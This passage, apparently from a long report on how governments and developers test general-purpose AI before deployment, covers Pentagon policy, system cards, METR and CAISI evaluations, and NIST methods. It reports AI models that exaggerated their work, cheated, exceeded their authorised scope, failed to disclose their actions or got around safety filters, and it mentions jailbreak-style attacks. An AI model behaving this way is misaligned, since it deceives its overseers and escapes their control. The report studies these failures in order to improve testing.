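### CNAS's recommendations

*Safe and Effective* (2025), published a month after the guidebook by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, examines how the Pentagon tests AI and autonomous systems. It argues that these systems pose problems that earlier military technology did not, because people often cannot tell why a system chooses a course of action and its behaviour depends on its training data. The report recommends identifying systems that need special testing by the characteristics that make them hard to test, without first agreeing on a definition of AI. It also recommends that contracts require suppliers to disclose which parts of a product use AI techniques, so that testers do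 not overlook "hidden AI".

The disclosure rule would be valuable for general-purpose models because a supplier can add them to existing software in a routine update. Without the rule, an army could approve a logistics program and find a year later that a language model was writing its movement orders.

CNAS also wants testers to have shared, validated simulation tools, and officials to turn principles such as equitability into something testers can measure. It particularly stresses involving operators early. At the report's launch, its author, Josh Wallin, described a DARPA program that beat a human pilot in simulated dogfights. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* reports that when DARPA put the program in a real aircraft with a test pilot on board, the pilots kept switching it off, often because of the same novel manoeuvres that had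 excited its developers in simulation.

The pilots' decisions show that a simulation without a pilot on board had left out something that determined whether anyone would use the program, though they do not prove that the manoeuvres were dangerous or ineffective. Wallin also worried about excessive procedure, and thought that a system for personnel administration needed a very different test from a weapon.

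Retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's first joint AI centre, said at the same event that the department was "not well postured yet" to test AI. Its test organisations were used to software that changed in blocks every couple of years, while AI might need updates within hours or days. He suggested training people in combat units to test updates, because a unit at war could not send every new version back to a central facility.

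### Thirty days to deploy a new model

In January 2026 the department committed itself to deploying new models much faster. Its AI strategy (Department of War, 2026), a six-page memorandum issued by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 9 January, directs the Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange with suppliers for the latest models to be deployable within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying models. The memorandum requires the ability to deploy the latest models that quickly. It does not require the department to deploy every leading model within 30 days, as news reports have said, but it gives officials little reason to wait.

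The memorandum lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate where they inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding. It also creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive non-statutory requirements. The board cannot waive acts of Congress, such as those that establish the operational test office, but it could presumably waive procedures in the department's own manuals, because those are policy. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, is responsible for the board. His office also oversees developmental testing and published the AI guidebook, so it both promotes thorough tests and runs the body that can excuse programmes from them.

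Hegseth argues for speed on the grounds that military AI is a race and that soldiers should not have to work with models that are months or years old. He writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him as saying that the department now treats barriers in areas including testing as operational risks. In GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, Michael complains that the department has never used AI to its full potential.

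Part of this argument has good support. Shanahan, who also warned against neglecting tests out of fear of China, said that AI left without updates during a war could become worse than no AI, because the enemy would learn to corrupt it. The strategy's plan to give operators systems and collect feedback within days is also close to what CNAS recommended.

The strategy proposes to judge AI projects by usage and by their effect on missions. Usage is a poor measure of quality, because officers who trust the logistics assistant too much may use it constantly and miss its mistakes. Mission effects are a better measure, provided someone compares them with what officers achieve without the assistant.

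A 30-day limit does not by itself rule out serious testing. At an hour per plan, two full-time officers could judge the 299 plans needed to support 99 percent reliability within a month, and 18 could judge the 2,995 needed for 99.9 percent. Either way, the army would have to prepare the scenarios before the model came out and have the officers ready.

### Whether testers can keep up

Critics doubt that the Pentagon has enough people to do this. A commentary in War on the Rocks, a national security magazine, reports that Hegseth cut the operational test office's staff roughly in half in May 2025 and gave the office seven days to make the change. The office has since removed nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list.

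The individual services' test agencies carry out most operational tests, so the cut mainly reduced independent oversight. The cut still matters because, under the AI manual, the office's director must approve departures from the procedures only for programmes on the oversight list. The Chief Digital and AI Office's responsible AI unit, which might have taken over some of the work, began developing clearer test procedures in spring 2026. According to the commentary, the unit then lost staff to a resignation scheme and a return-to-office order.

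The commentary agrees that many of the barriers were long overdue for removal, and notes that it can take 12 to 18 months to certify a system as secure enough for a government network. However, it argues that the board cannot supply the engineers, computing power and data that testers lack, even though it can waive requirements. In the meantime, the department relies heavily on benchmarks from the companies whose models it is evaluating.

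They also say that the department missed its July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects and has not commented on their progress. This silence is weak evidence about the projects themselves, because some concern intelligence and combat planning and may have been demonstrated privately. But outsiders have no results with which to check the department's claims for its approach.

*Governance as a “Blocker”*, a legal commentary on the strategy, also criticizes the requirement that the department's contracts permit "any lawful use" of a model, arguing that this moves responsibility for managing risk from the supplier to the government. A company that forbids certain uses has in effect decided that its model is unfit for them. If the government removes those limits, it needs its own tests to decide where the model is fit for use, and the commentary points out that the workforce that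 would oversee this is shrinking.

The strategy does call for one new kind of test, giving the Chief Digital and AI Office 90 days to establish benchmarks for "model objectivity", another primary criterion for buying models. A critic quoted in R Street Institute's *Tech leader* asks what objectivity would mean when a model assesses an enemy's intentions or recommends targets. Testers can check a model's answer about a missile's range against a known fact, but they have no such fact for checking its judgement of whether a rival government is bluffing. A benchmark built from questions with known answers would therefore lack construct validity for such judgements.

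In June, NSPM-11 partly addressed critics' concerns by making assurance one of its four main themes and calling for standard test methods and a reserve of outside experts. According to War on the Rocks, however, it did not fund the assurance work or assign it to a particular office.

### Chatbots on GenAI.mil

In December 2025, the Pentagon announced GenAI.mil, its portal to commercial AI models for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors, beginning with Google's Gemini. ChatGPT and Grok joined on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The Pentagon's version of ChatGPT is for unclassified work with many documents, including planning and logistics, so the logistics assistant resembles a product that officers can already use.

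The department announced that all three models had cleared Impact Level 5, an authorisation for systems that store and process sensitive unclassified data. This check is useful because officers will paste internal documents into the chatbot, but it does not cover the quality of the answers. A model could meet every requirement and still give a convoy a route that includes a road that does not exist. The department may have tested accuracy too, but it does not appear to have published any results.

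Officials said in December that ChatGPT and Grok would follow soon, but nearly nine months passed before staff could use them. Bringing in a new supplier is harder than updating a model already in place, so later updates may take much closer to 30 days. It would then be easier to see how much testing fits into that time.

A contract dispute kept Anthropic's Claude off the portal. The company wanted terms barring the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in connection with lethal autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon demanded access for any lawful purpose. The department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered staff to remove its products from national security systems. Vincent reports that in late August a federal judge ruled the designation and the related actions "illegal and baseless". The dispute was about who decides how the military may use a model, and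 neither side's case depended on a test of how well Claude performed.

### Claude and Maven in combat

Claude had a more consequential role in Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that grew out of Project Maven. War on the Rocks reports that US Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets, or about one every 86 seconds, in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, a 38-day campaign.

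The commentary does not explain how Claude contributed to each target, how closely officers checked its suggestions or how many were wrong. It therefore gives a rate of output, based on one magazine's report, but not the quality of the targeting. There is also no public record of any test that Claude and Maven together had to pass before the campaign.

The latest public test results for Maven are from 2024. In evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Those figures cover only object recognition, so they don't show how well a language model ranks targets. Maven may also have improved a great deal since 2024.

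Speed makes human review harder to rely on. Intelligence officials have spoken of using Maven to make 1,000 high-quality targeting decisions an hour. If 20 officers shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. A test that gave officers ten minutes per suggestion would not show how many errors they would catch in 72 seconds, so testers would have to reproduce the pace as well as the task.

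### The request for an evaluation harness

In March 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for better tools to test AI models, under the name MYSTIC DEPOT. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026) describes a harness that would connect to any supplier's model, run it on a set of tasks, and score and report the results. Much of this would happen automatically when a new model arrived. The harness would also have to work on classified networks and on computers with no outside connection.

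Two of the required functions go beyond ordinary benchmark software. The harness must simulate failing or intermittent communications, so testers can see what an assistant does when half of its road reports don't arrive. It must also attack the model automatically, for example with text designed to make the model ignore its instructions.

The government also asked for mission benchmarks. Suppliers must show how they would identify the abilities a mission requires, divide them into measurable tasks and write realistic scenarios. According to ExecutiveGov, the benchmarks must be valid and reliable, distinguish better models from worse ones, and be hard to game. Suppliers would use openly available models to establish a baseline score. Peck adds that a decision maker should be able to tell from the results what counts as a good score, which is seldom possible with public benchmarks.

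The most valuable requirement is a comparison of people alone, AI alone, and people and AI together. Suppose officers produce acceptable plans for 80 of 100 requests, the assistant for 85, and officers using the assistant for 83. The officers do better with the assistant than without it, but they also reject or spoil some of its acceptable plans. If the combined figure were 92, they would be correcting some of the assistant's errors. A test of the assistant alone would give 85 in both cases.

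Such comparisons need many trials. With 100 requests per group, a difference between 85 and 83 percent could easily be chance. Testers would need nearly 700 requests in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 85 to 90 percent. At an hour per plan, judging all three groups would take one officer about a year. Giving every group the same requests would reduce the number needed, but finishing within 30 days would still require several judges.

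The harness could therefore speed up the automatic part of an evaluation much more than the part that depends on expert judgement. The request does call for tools that let experts review workload, usability and mission performance. Responses were due on 24 March, within two weeks of the request. The government does not appear to have announced a winner or published results.

### Civilian agencies

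Civilian rules are based on the decision an AI system influences, so officials do not have to describe everything the system can do. The White House Office of Management and Budget set the main US rules in memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025, which replaced the 2024 memorandum cited in the Pentagon's guidebook. AI counts as high-impact, and is subject to extra rules, when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on rights or safety. An agency would have to follow the extra rules if it used a model to decide disability claims, but not if it used the same model to draft a newsletter.

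Before using high-impact AI, an agency must test it in a way that reflects the results expected in real use, and assess its likely effects. It must also train the system's operators, monitor the system, keep people responsible for its actions and let those affected appeal. If a supplier will not reveal its code, model or data, the agency can test the system by sending it queries and examining the answers. The rule can therefore be applied to commercial language models. However, the memorandum sets no pass mark and no minimum number of trials, so one agency might test a system on 3,000 past claims and another on only 30.

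Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the system. Limited pilots are exempt, and agencies' chief AI officers can grant written waivers. The memorandum does not apply to AI in national security systems, so it would not have required a test of Claude in Maven.

Canada has taken a similar approach since 2019 under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which gives each department less discretion. Officials complete a standard questionnaire that places a system at one of four impact levels, and they publish the result. Before launch, they must test the data for unintended bias. Systems at the second level or above also need a review by a qualified expert, and at the two highest levels a person must make the final decision.

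Both governments give testers a defined use to examine, which is close to what Wang and colleagues recommend for general-purpose AI. This approach can miss uses that develop without approval. An agency might buy a chatbot for office work, and a caseworker might then ask it to summarise an applicant's file before deciding the claim. If the summary leaves out a medical report, the chatbot may have determined the outcome, even though nobody assessed it for that purpose. To catch such cases, the agency would have to review regularly what its staff ask the chatbot to do and test the unexpected uses.

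## What is tested before a company releases or adopts such a system?

Before releasing a general-purpose model, a developer mostly tests whether it could help cause serious harm and whether it stays within its instructions. A company or hospital considering the model needs to know whether it would do a particular job better than the people and software already doing it. Developers publish a great deal of evidence relevant to release decisions, but evidence relevant to adoption is much scarcer and is often only a customer testimonial in a product announcement.

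A developer deciding whether to release a model and an organization deciding whether to adopt it can easily reach different conclusions. A model that plans badly may be harmless enough to release but useless to a logistics officer. If a model plans hospital moves very well and is also good at breaking into hospital networks, the officer would want it, but the developer might have to hold it back.

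### One threshold from definition to verdict

Leading developers have policies that define dangerous capabilities and set a threshold for each. They test a new model against these thresholds and publish the results in a document called a system card. A good example is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards.

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns the automation of AI research, because AI that speeds up its own development could improve faster than people can make it safe. Models cross the threshold if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, within a factor of five. The threshold is also crossed if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress that probably results from automation. To identify such an acceleration, Anthropic looks for a sustained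 doubling of its pace of progress that it can attribute to AI.

Anthropic relied mainly on its staff's experience, rather than formal tests, to judge whether Mythos 5.1 could replace them. It has stopped running many of its older automated research tasks because recent models beat the best human scores on them. Staff used Mythos 5.1 extensively before release and did not find it close to replacing them. The model often stated guesses as facts when it could easily have checked them, exaggerated how much it had finished, and ignored important instructions.

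Anthropic also used a test called CoBench, in which a model gets the company's code, logs and messages as they stood at a past moment and has to find the cause of a fault that engineers later solved. Another model grades the answer. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its researchers would score at least 85 percent. Mythos 5.1 scored below that, and slightly below an older model, Claude Opus 5, although Anthropic's impression was that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more useful for this kind of work. So even a test built from a company's own problems may not rank models the way their users would.

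For the second condition, Anthropic combined benchmark results into an index. Mythos 5.1 scored 161.98 (95 percent confidence interval 158.20 to 169.00), up from 159.46 for Mythos 5. The interval is more than four times as wide as the gain. Anthropic concluded that progress was continuing at roughly its earlier rate. It also consulted internal measures of research speed, many of which it keeps secret, but conceded that these measures would be slow to show a recent acceleration.

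The verdict was that Mythos 5.1 did not cross the threshold. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same verdict on that model, which the company rated as equal to or slightly better than Mythos 5.1 at AI research.

### Ten days of access, then eleven weeks

METR, the non-profit that measures task length, examined Mythos 5.1 before its release. It had access to the model for ten working days, and it also drew on scores that Anthropic supplied for 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. In METR's own three tests, the model did very well in a contest to train a small language model quickly, but fell below expert level at open-ended research and at judging conceptual arguments. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

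Anthropic accurately described these findings as consistent with its own assessment. However, METR stated in a footnote that it had not tried to verify compliance with any specific threshold. A reader who saw only Anthropic's summary might think that an outsider had confirmed Anthropic's verdict.

METR's agreements with the companies also limited what it could publish. It evaluated Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, and says Anthropic could review and edit its summary before METR approved the final text. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a version without the usual safeguards and access to the model's raw reasoning. According to METR (2026), it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. The published post still contained plenty of criticism, including an account of Sol's cheating, but outsiders can't know what either company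 would have refused to let METR publish.

A longer investigation by METR made Anthropic's verdict look less certain. METR worked with the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and produced the estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. It attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, though it considered that share very uncertain.

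Those figures put the company close to its own threshold. If AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase when the pace doubles, AI alone would make progress about 1.8 times as fast. With the same share, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times becomes roughly 1.2 to 2.6, so the figure could be below or above two. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing in a post quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have been crossed already. This was her own reading of the study and Anthropic's policy.

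In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

This threshold is hard to check one release at a time, because it depends on how fast the whole company is working, including with unreleased models. METR estimated from Anthropic's benchmark index that the pace was 1.9 times the earlier one. The system card for another model, Haiku 5.5, had given 1.7 times, and Infobae reports that METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased models.

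Outsiders cannot fully check METR's conclusions either, and must take them largely on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to verify but argued, plausibly, that the details were commercially sensitive and would help other developers speed up. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him promising a further report on where the company stands against its policy.

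### Changing the threshold

Developers that set their own thresholds can also change them. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons.

A model met the old weapons threshold if it could significantly help people develop such weapons. To meet the new one, it must be able to stand in for world-leading specialists because, Anthropic argues, the scarcity of their expertise is the main obstacle to developing novel weapons. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, objects that the change makes the threshold strictly harder to cross, since other kinds of help no longer count. He also complains that Anthropic called the change a revision in its policy but a clarification in its system card.

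If a company changes the definition of a threshold between two models, "not crossed" means something different for each. The company may have good reason for the change, such as a better understanding of how an attack might happen. Companies could help by reporting the verdict under both definitions for at least one release.

The new definition leaves much room for judgement, as Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.1 shows. In one exercise, biologists used the model to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of general biologists from those of plant disease specialists, and the best general team beat one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic accepted that, in this exercise, the generalists had largely made up for their lack of expertise. It still ruled that the model had not crossed the threshold, because the model rarely produced new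 ideas and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. The exercise had only five teams, too few to settle the question either way.

### When the verdict depends on safeguards

A developer may release a model even if it crosses a threshold. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as able to give significant help to someone with basic technical training who wants to make a known chemical or biological weapon. It released the model with filters that block dangerous exchanges, limits on who can switch the filters off, and rewards for people who report ways around them. The company considers the remaining risk low but not negligible.

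In such cases the decision to release depends on whether the safeguards work, and the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending and programmes for Congress, has found that they can fail. In November 2026, it reported that safeguards on four leading chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) had failed to stop its investigators from developing detailed plans for terrorist attacks, according to *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026).

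The finding shows that safeguards are no guarantee against determined misuse, so a company that adopts one of these chatbots should not assume that the developer's filters will stop a malicious employee or customer. The finding does not show how often the safeguards fail, or how many people could carry out such a plan.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

Testing can stop a release. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests, the model did not accurately disclose its actions.

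These are failures of propensity, and an ordinary ability test could easily miss them. Jain said that OpenAI had made progress on "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets difficult. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits. The logistics assistant would face the same trade-off. If a depot does not answer, a persistent assistant keeps looking for fuel, which is useful, but it might also book a supplier that nobody authorised.

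OpenAI's decision to scrap the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that its tests mattered, because the company gave up a launch in its main products and announced this a day before its annual developer conference. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which OpenAI's safety chief did not name in the published account. Without the scores, nobody outside the company can tell how far the model fell short or whether a rival's released model would have failed too.

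Comparing a model with its predecessor can reveal a decline, but it does not establish that the predecessor was safe. If GPT-6 Astra had exceeded its authority in 5 percent of tests and GPT-6.1 in 8 percent, the newer model would be worse, but the army might find either rate unacceptable.

### Government access before release

The US government can now examine some models before their public release. CAISI, its testing centre within NIST, first made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and later added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers also give it versions with weaker safeguards, and the newer agreements allow testing in classified settings.

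Testing in classified settings gives CAISI an advantage over most outside testers, because staff with security clearances can design tests around threats that the government does not discuss in public.

CAISI has published some of its work, such as its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, but does not appear to have published results for most of the 40 evaluations. Outsiders generally cannot tell which unreleased models it examined, what it found or whether a developer changed anything as a result. So the number of evaluations shows that CAISI is active but does not help a buyer choose between models.

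In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which added a voluntary process for models with advanced cyber capabilities. National security agencies are to develop a classified benchmark, and a model that exceeds a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government asks participating developers for access to such a model for up to 30 days before "trusted partners", including companies that run critical infrastructure, get early access.

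Thirty days is long enough to run many automated attacks on a simulated network, but too short for a study like the eight-week trial with biology novices, even if researchers had recruited every participant in advance. The order focuses on cyber capabilities, which makes the limit less of a problem because software can score much of that work.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu criticises the order for having the director of the National Security Agency both help set the standard and make the final decision on whether a model meets it. She argues that this leaves no outside expert in a position to catch a mistake. The government has also published no criteria for choosing trusted partners, so a company cannot find out why it was left out.

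Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MITRE or MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards, while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. She also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. An outside assessment would take time and money, but she considers this manageable because the centres already work for the Department of Defense.

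Relying on defence contracts also weakens the proposal a little, because the centre would be independent of the developers but not of the government, and the National Security Agency is part of the Department of Defense. The centre could still catch technical errors, such as a benchmark that a model can pass by recognising a published attack, but it would be a weaker check on an agency that wanted a particular answer. Some secrecy is justified in any case, because developers could more easily train for a public benchmark.

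### Legal duties in the EU and Illinois

The European Union's AI Act sets extra rules for general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", and presumes that a model does so if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must evaluate these models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. They must also reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

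The Act calls for evaluation with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, but it does not specify a test, number of trials or pass mark. A voluntary code of practice gives more detail. Developers that sign it define their own levels of risk, explain why the remaining risk is acceptable and normally bring in independent evaluators. Anthropic, for example, applies its own thresholds under a single framework for complying with both the EU code and California's transparency law.

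Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. An audit can establish whether a developer ran the tests it promised and reported them honestly, but a developer could pass with a poor test if it ran the test as described. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 three weeks apart, so an annual auditor would also examine most models only after people had been using them for months.

Lawmakers have a good reason to require a process instead of prescribing methods, because the tests can then change with the models. If the EU had written SWE-bench Verified into law in 2024, developers might still have to report scores on a benchmark that its creator has abandoned. But without a common test or pass mark, regulators have to judge each developer's argument separately, and two companies can comply after doing very different amounts of testing.

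### Why a buyer has to test again

All of this concerns the model in general, but a buyer uses it for a particular job. Mythos 5.1's results on factual questions show why the difference matters. It declined fewer questions than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones, with about the same net score.

Suppose one model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 10 incorrectly, and leaves 30 unanswered, while another answers 66 correctly and 17 incorrectly, and leaves 17 unanswered. If a correct answer earns one point and an incorrect answer loses one, they score 50 and 49. A student revising for an exam might prefer the second model. The army would probably prefer the first, because an officer can look up a missing answer about a bridge but may not notice a false one.

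How much rare misbehaviour matters also depends on what the system controls. In monitoring internal use, Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 getting around safety filters or faulty permission checks in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored outputs. That rate may be acceptable for a chatbot that controls nothing. If the logistics assistant produced a million outputs a year, the same rate would allow up to 100 such cases, and the army would want to know whether any of them could send a convoy order without a signature.

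A buyer may not get the model that scored highest on the benchmarks. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic redirects most cybersecurity tasks sent to Opus 5.5 to an older model, Opus 4.8. This is a sensible release policy because it keeps a powerful tool away from criminals. But a security firm that chose Opus 5.5 for its test scores would often be using Opus 4.8, unless Anthropic approved the firm for wider access.

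Early customers run their own tests. Deloitte's Carl Bennett said that Opus 5.5 caught 72 percent of known bugs in code reviews at its lowest effort setting, compared with 56 percent for Opus 5 at high effort, and gave fewer false alarms. This is more informative than praise because it includes a baseline, but the baseline is another AI model, so the figures do not show whether either model does better than Deloitte's human reviewers. The published remark also did not give the number of bugs. A gap of that size could be due to chance with 50 bugs, but that would be very unlikely with 500. Anthropic also chose which customers to quote.

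### A test in Nairobi clinics

A much better example comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi. It worked with OpenAI to test AI Consult, a tool based on the GPT-4o model that checks a clinician's notes and decisions during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. The clinician decides how to respond to each warning. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians who had the tool with those who did not, over 39,849 visits at 15 clinics.

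Independent physicians then looked for errors in a sample of the visits. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. These are relative reductions, so if clinicians without the tool made diagnostic errors in 30 of every 100 visits, those with it would make them in about 25.

The researchers compared the combined performance of clinician and software with the clinics' normal care, so the tool did not have to answer every medical question correctly. They tested it with the clinics' usual patients, equipment and time pressure. A system card could not have provided this evidence, however well the model did on medical benchmarks.

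The result has limits. OpenAI helped run the study, which tested a product based on its own model. The physicians judged written records, so some of the improvement could reflect better notes rather than better care. The study did not find a statistically reliable difference in how patients said they felt afterwards, but a benefit would be hard to detect because most patients in primary care recover anyway.

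The clinics also had to encourage their staff to use the tool, which the researchers considered necessary for the results. A hospital that bought the same software but didn't encourage staff to use it might therefore see less benefit. A newer model might do better than GPT-4o, but it could also give more warnings, which busy clinicians might start to ignore. Penda could test this by giving the newer model to some clinicians first and comparing their errors with those of colleagues still using GPT-4o.

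## Which methods could support a decision to deploy?

The strongest support for a decision to deploy a general-purpose system comes from a trial that tests one defined use with the people who will do the work and compares the results with their current performance. Hidden test data, repeated runs and better statistics can make such a trial more trustworthy. But people disagree about what exactly a decision-maker should be approving.

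### Four positions on approval

Deployers could approve particular uses instead of whole models, in line with Wang and colleagues' advice to regulators. Testers then have a defined task and a group of people to compare the system with. NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (August 2026) sets out a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own goals. Its one worked example shows how to use the method but not whether such assessments predict results at work. The main objection to this approach is that if a system has five hundred possible uses, a buyer who approves only five gives up most of what they paid for.

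Others would approve a model on its measured abilities. In 2024 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, proposed licences for the most advanced general systems. Developers would have to prove that a system was suitable for release, and independent auditors could block it. One assessment would serve every buyer, and it could catch a dangerous ability that a hospital testing its own use would never look for. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) also supports broad assessment, but on the grounds that what matters for deployment is how consistently a model performs across many tasks. The weakness of this approach is that it infers how a model will perform in a job from its measured abilities. Even the demand scales, which predict answers on unfamiliar benchmarks fairly well, have no published record of predicting success at work.

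A third approach is to deploy in stages, starting with a few users, monitoring the results and testing again as use expands. NIST considers monitoring crucial because AI systems can behave unpredictably once deployed. Real users also make requests that testers would not have thought of. However, monitoring detects failures only after they have affected people, and it may miss some. After three workshops and a literature review, NIST (2026) catalogued gaps in current practice and reported repeated calls for more guidance on field studies and incident monitoring.

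Missy Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, wants to ban the use of generative AI to control or guide any weapon. Her argument in *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* extends to any system whose failure could injure or kill. She wants the ban to last until researchers can predict when a model is likely to hallucinate and testers have a proper science of certification, including physical test ranges. AFCEA's *Industry and Academia Emphasize Vital Role of T&E* reports her warning against putting generative AI into safety-critical systems when no branch of government can check that it meets even basic requirements.

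Her best evidence comes from self-driving cars. She reports that cars that braked for objects that weren't there have caused about twice as many crashes as cars that missed real ones, and that researchers still can't predict when these false detections will happen. She also doubts that human supervision would make a weapon safe, because operators who receive a lot of false information under time pressure tend to follow the machine without question.

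Her figures for language models are weaker because most come from GPT-4, which succeeded in about 12 percent of attempts in one planning study, and newer models are much better. But her argument doesn't depend on a particular error rate. Even a 1 percent error rate can be unacceptable if nobody knows which outputs are wrong and there is no time to check them.

The most serious objection to a ban, which Cummings herself raises, is that it could delay the evidence needed to lift it. Developers did not know how common false braking was until they had collected data from cars on real roads. She proposes test ranges as a solution, though she admits they would be very expensive. Cummings (2026) also qualifies her position in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, where she recommends strict governance and testing for AI-enabled weapons "rather than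 outright bans" but still calls generative AI highly unsuitable for them.

An army can combine these policies. For example, it could shortlist models by ability, approve one for drafting plans for road moves, introduce it at a single base and still keep it away from weapons. Cummings's rule makes the most sense where a mistake is irreversible and nobody has time to catch it, while elsewhere the decision depends on how good the evidence is.

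### Test data that developers cannot see

NIST's new programme of voluntary tests on unseen data, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), began in July 2026. Organisations with unpublished data can submit a dataset and a task. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three tests, all of which use images and text:

| Test | Trials | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Reading measurements from quantum dots, tiny devices that trap single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error |
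| Checking variants in human genomes | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Recognising public safety events | 3,000 | Detection cost |

A detection cost combines missed events and false alarms, usually with a weight for each. If a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm, a model with 5 misses and 100 false alarms scores 150, and one with 12 misses and 10 false alarms scores 130, so the second model is better. If a miss counts twenty times as much, they score 200 and 250, and the first model is better. The weights reflect a judgement about how much each kind of error matters in the intended use, and a buyer should check whether they agree with that judgement.

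The programme is at an early stage. NIST launched it with results from a single model, which the overview calls only "Example Model 1" (NIST, 2026). NIST plans to expand it in four phases, eventually to hundreds of tests, but has set no dates for the phases. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, the evaluation period was due to begin in August.

Hidden questions can still have little to do with a buyer's work. NIST warns in its *FAQs* that people should not expect similar results on new data and tasks. For a buyer, the most useful part of AITE may be the option to submit data. A vehicle workshop, for example, could submit its own repair records and learn how several models handle them. The workshop would still have to test the finished product with its own staff.

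### What an average score hides

NIST has also tried to improve how people run and interpret benchmarks. In January 2026 it published draft guidance, NIST AI 800-2, and *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until the end of March. NIST does not appear to have published a final version. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark Testing*, reports that under the draft, evaluators should write down what they want to measure and how they will use the result before they choose a benchmark. They should also say whether the benchmark measures that directly or is only a proxy. The guidance is voluntary, and NIST acknowledges in it that automated benchmarks suit stable tasks with checkable answers better than changing or subjective ones.

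A companion report, NIST AI 800-3, deals with a common confusion about accuracy. NIST's *New Report* separates benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on all similar questions. Suppose a model answers n questions k times each. Let W be the average variation between runs of the same question, and B the variation between questions in the model's chance of success. The standard errors are then

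benchmark accuracy: √(W / (nk))

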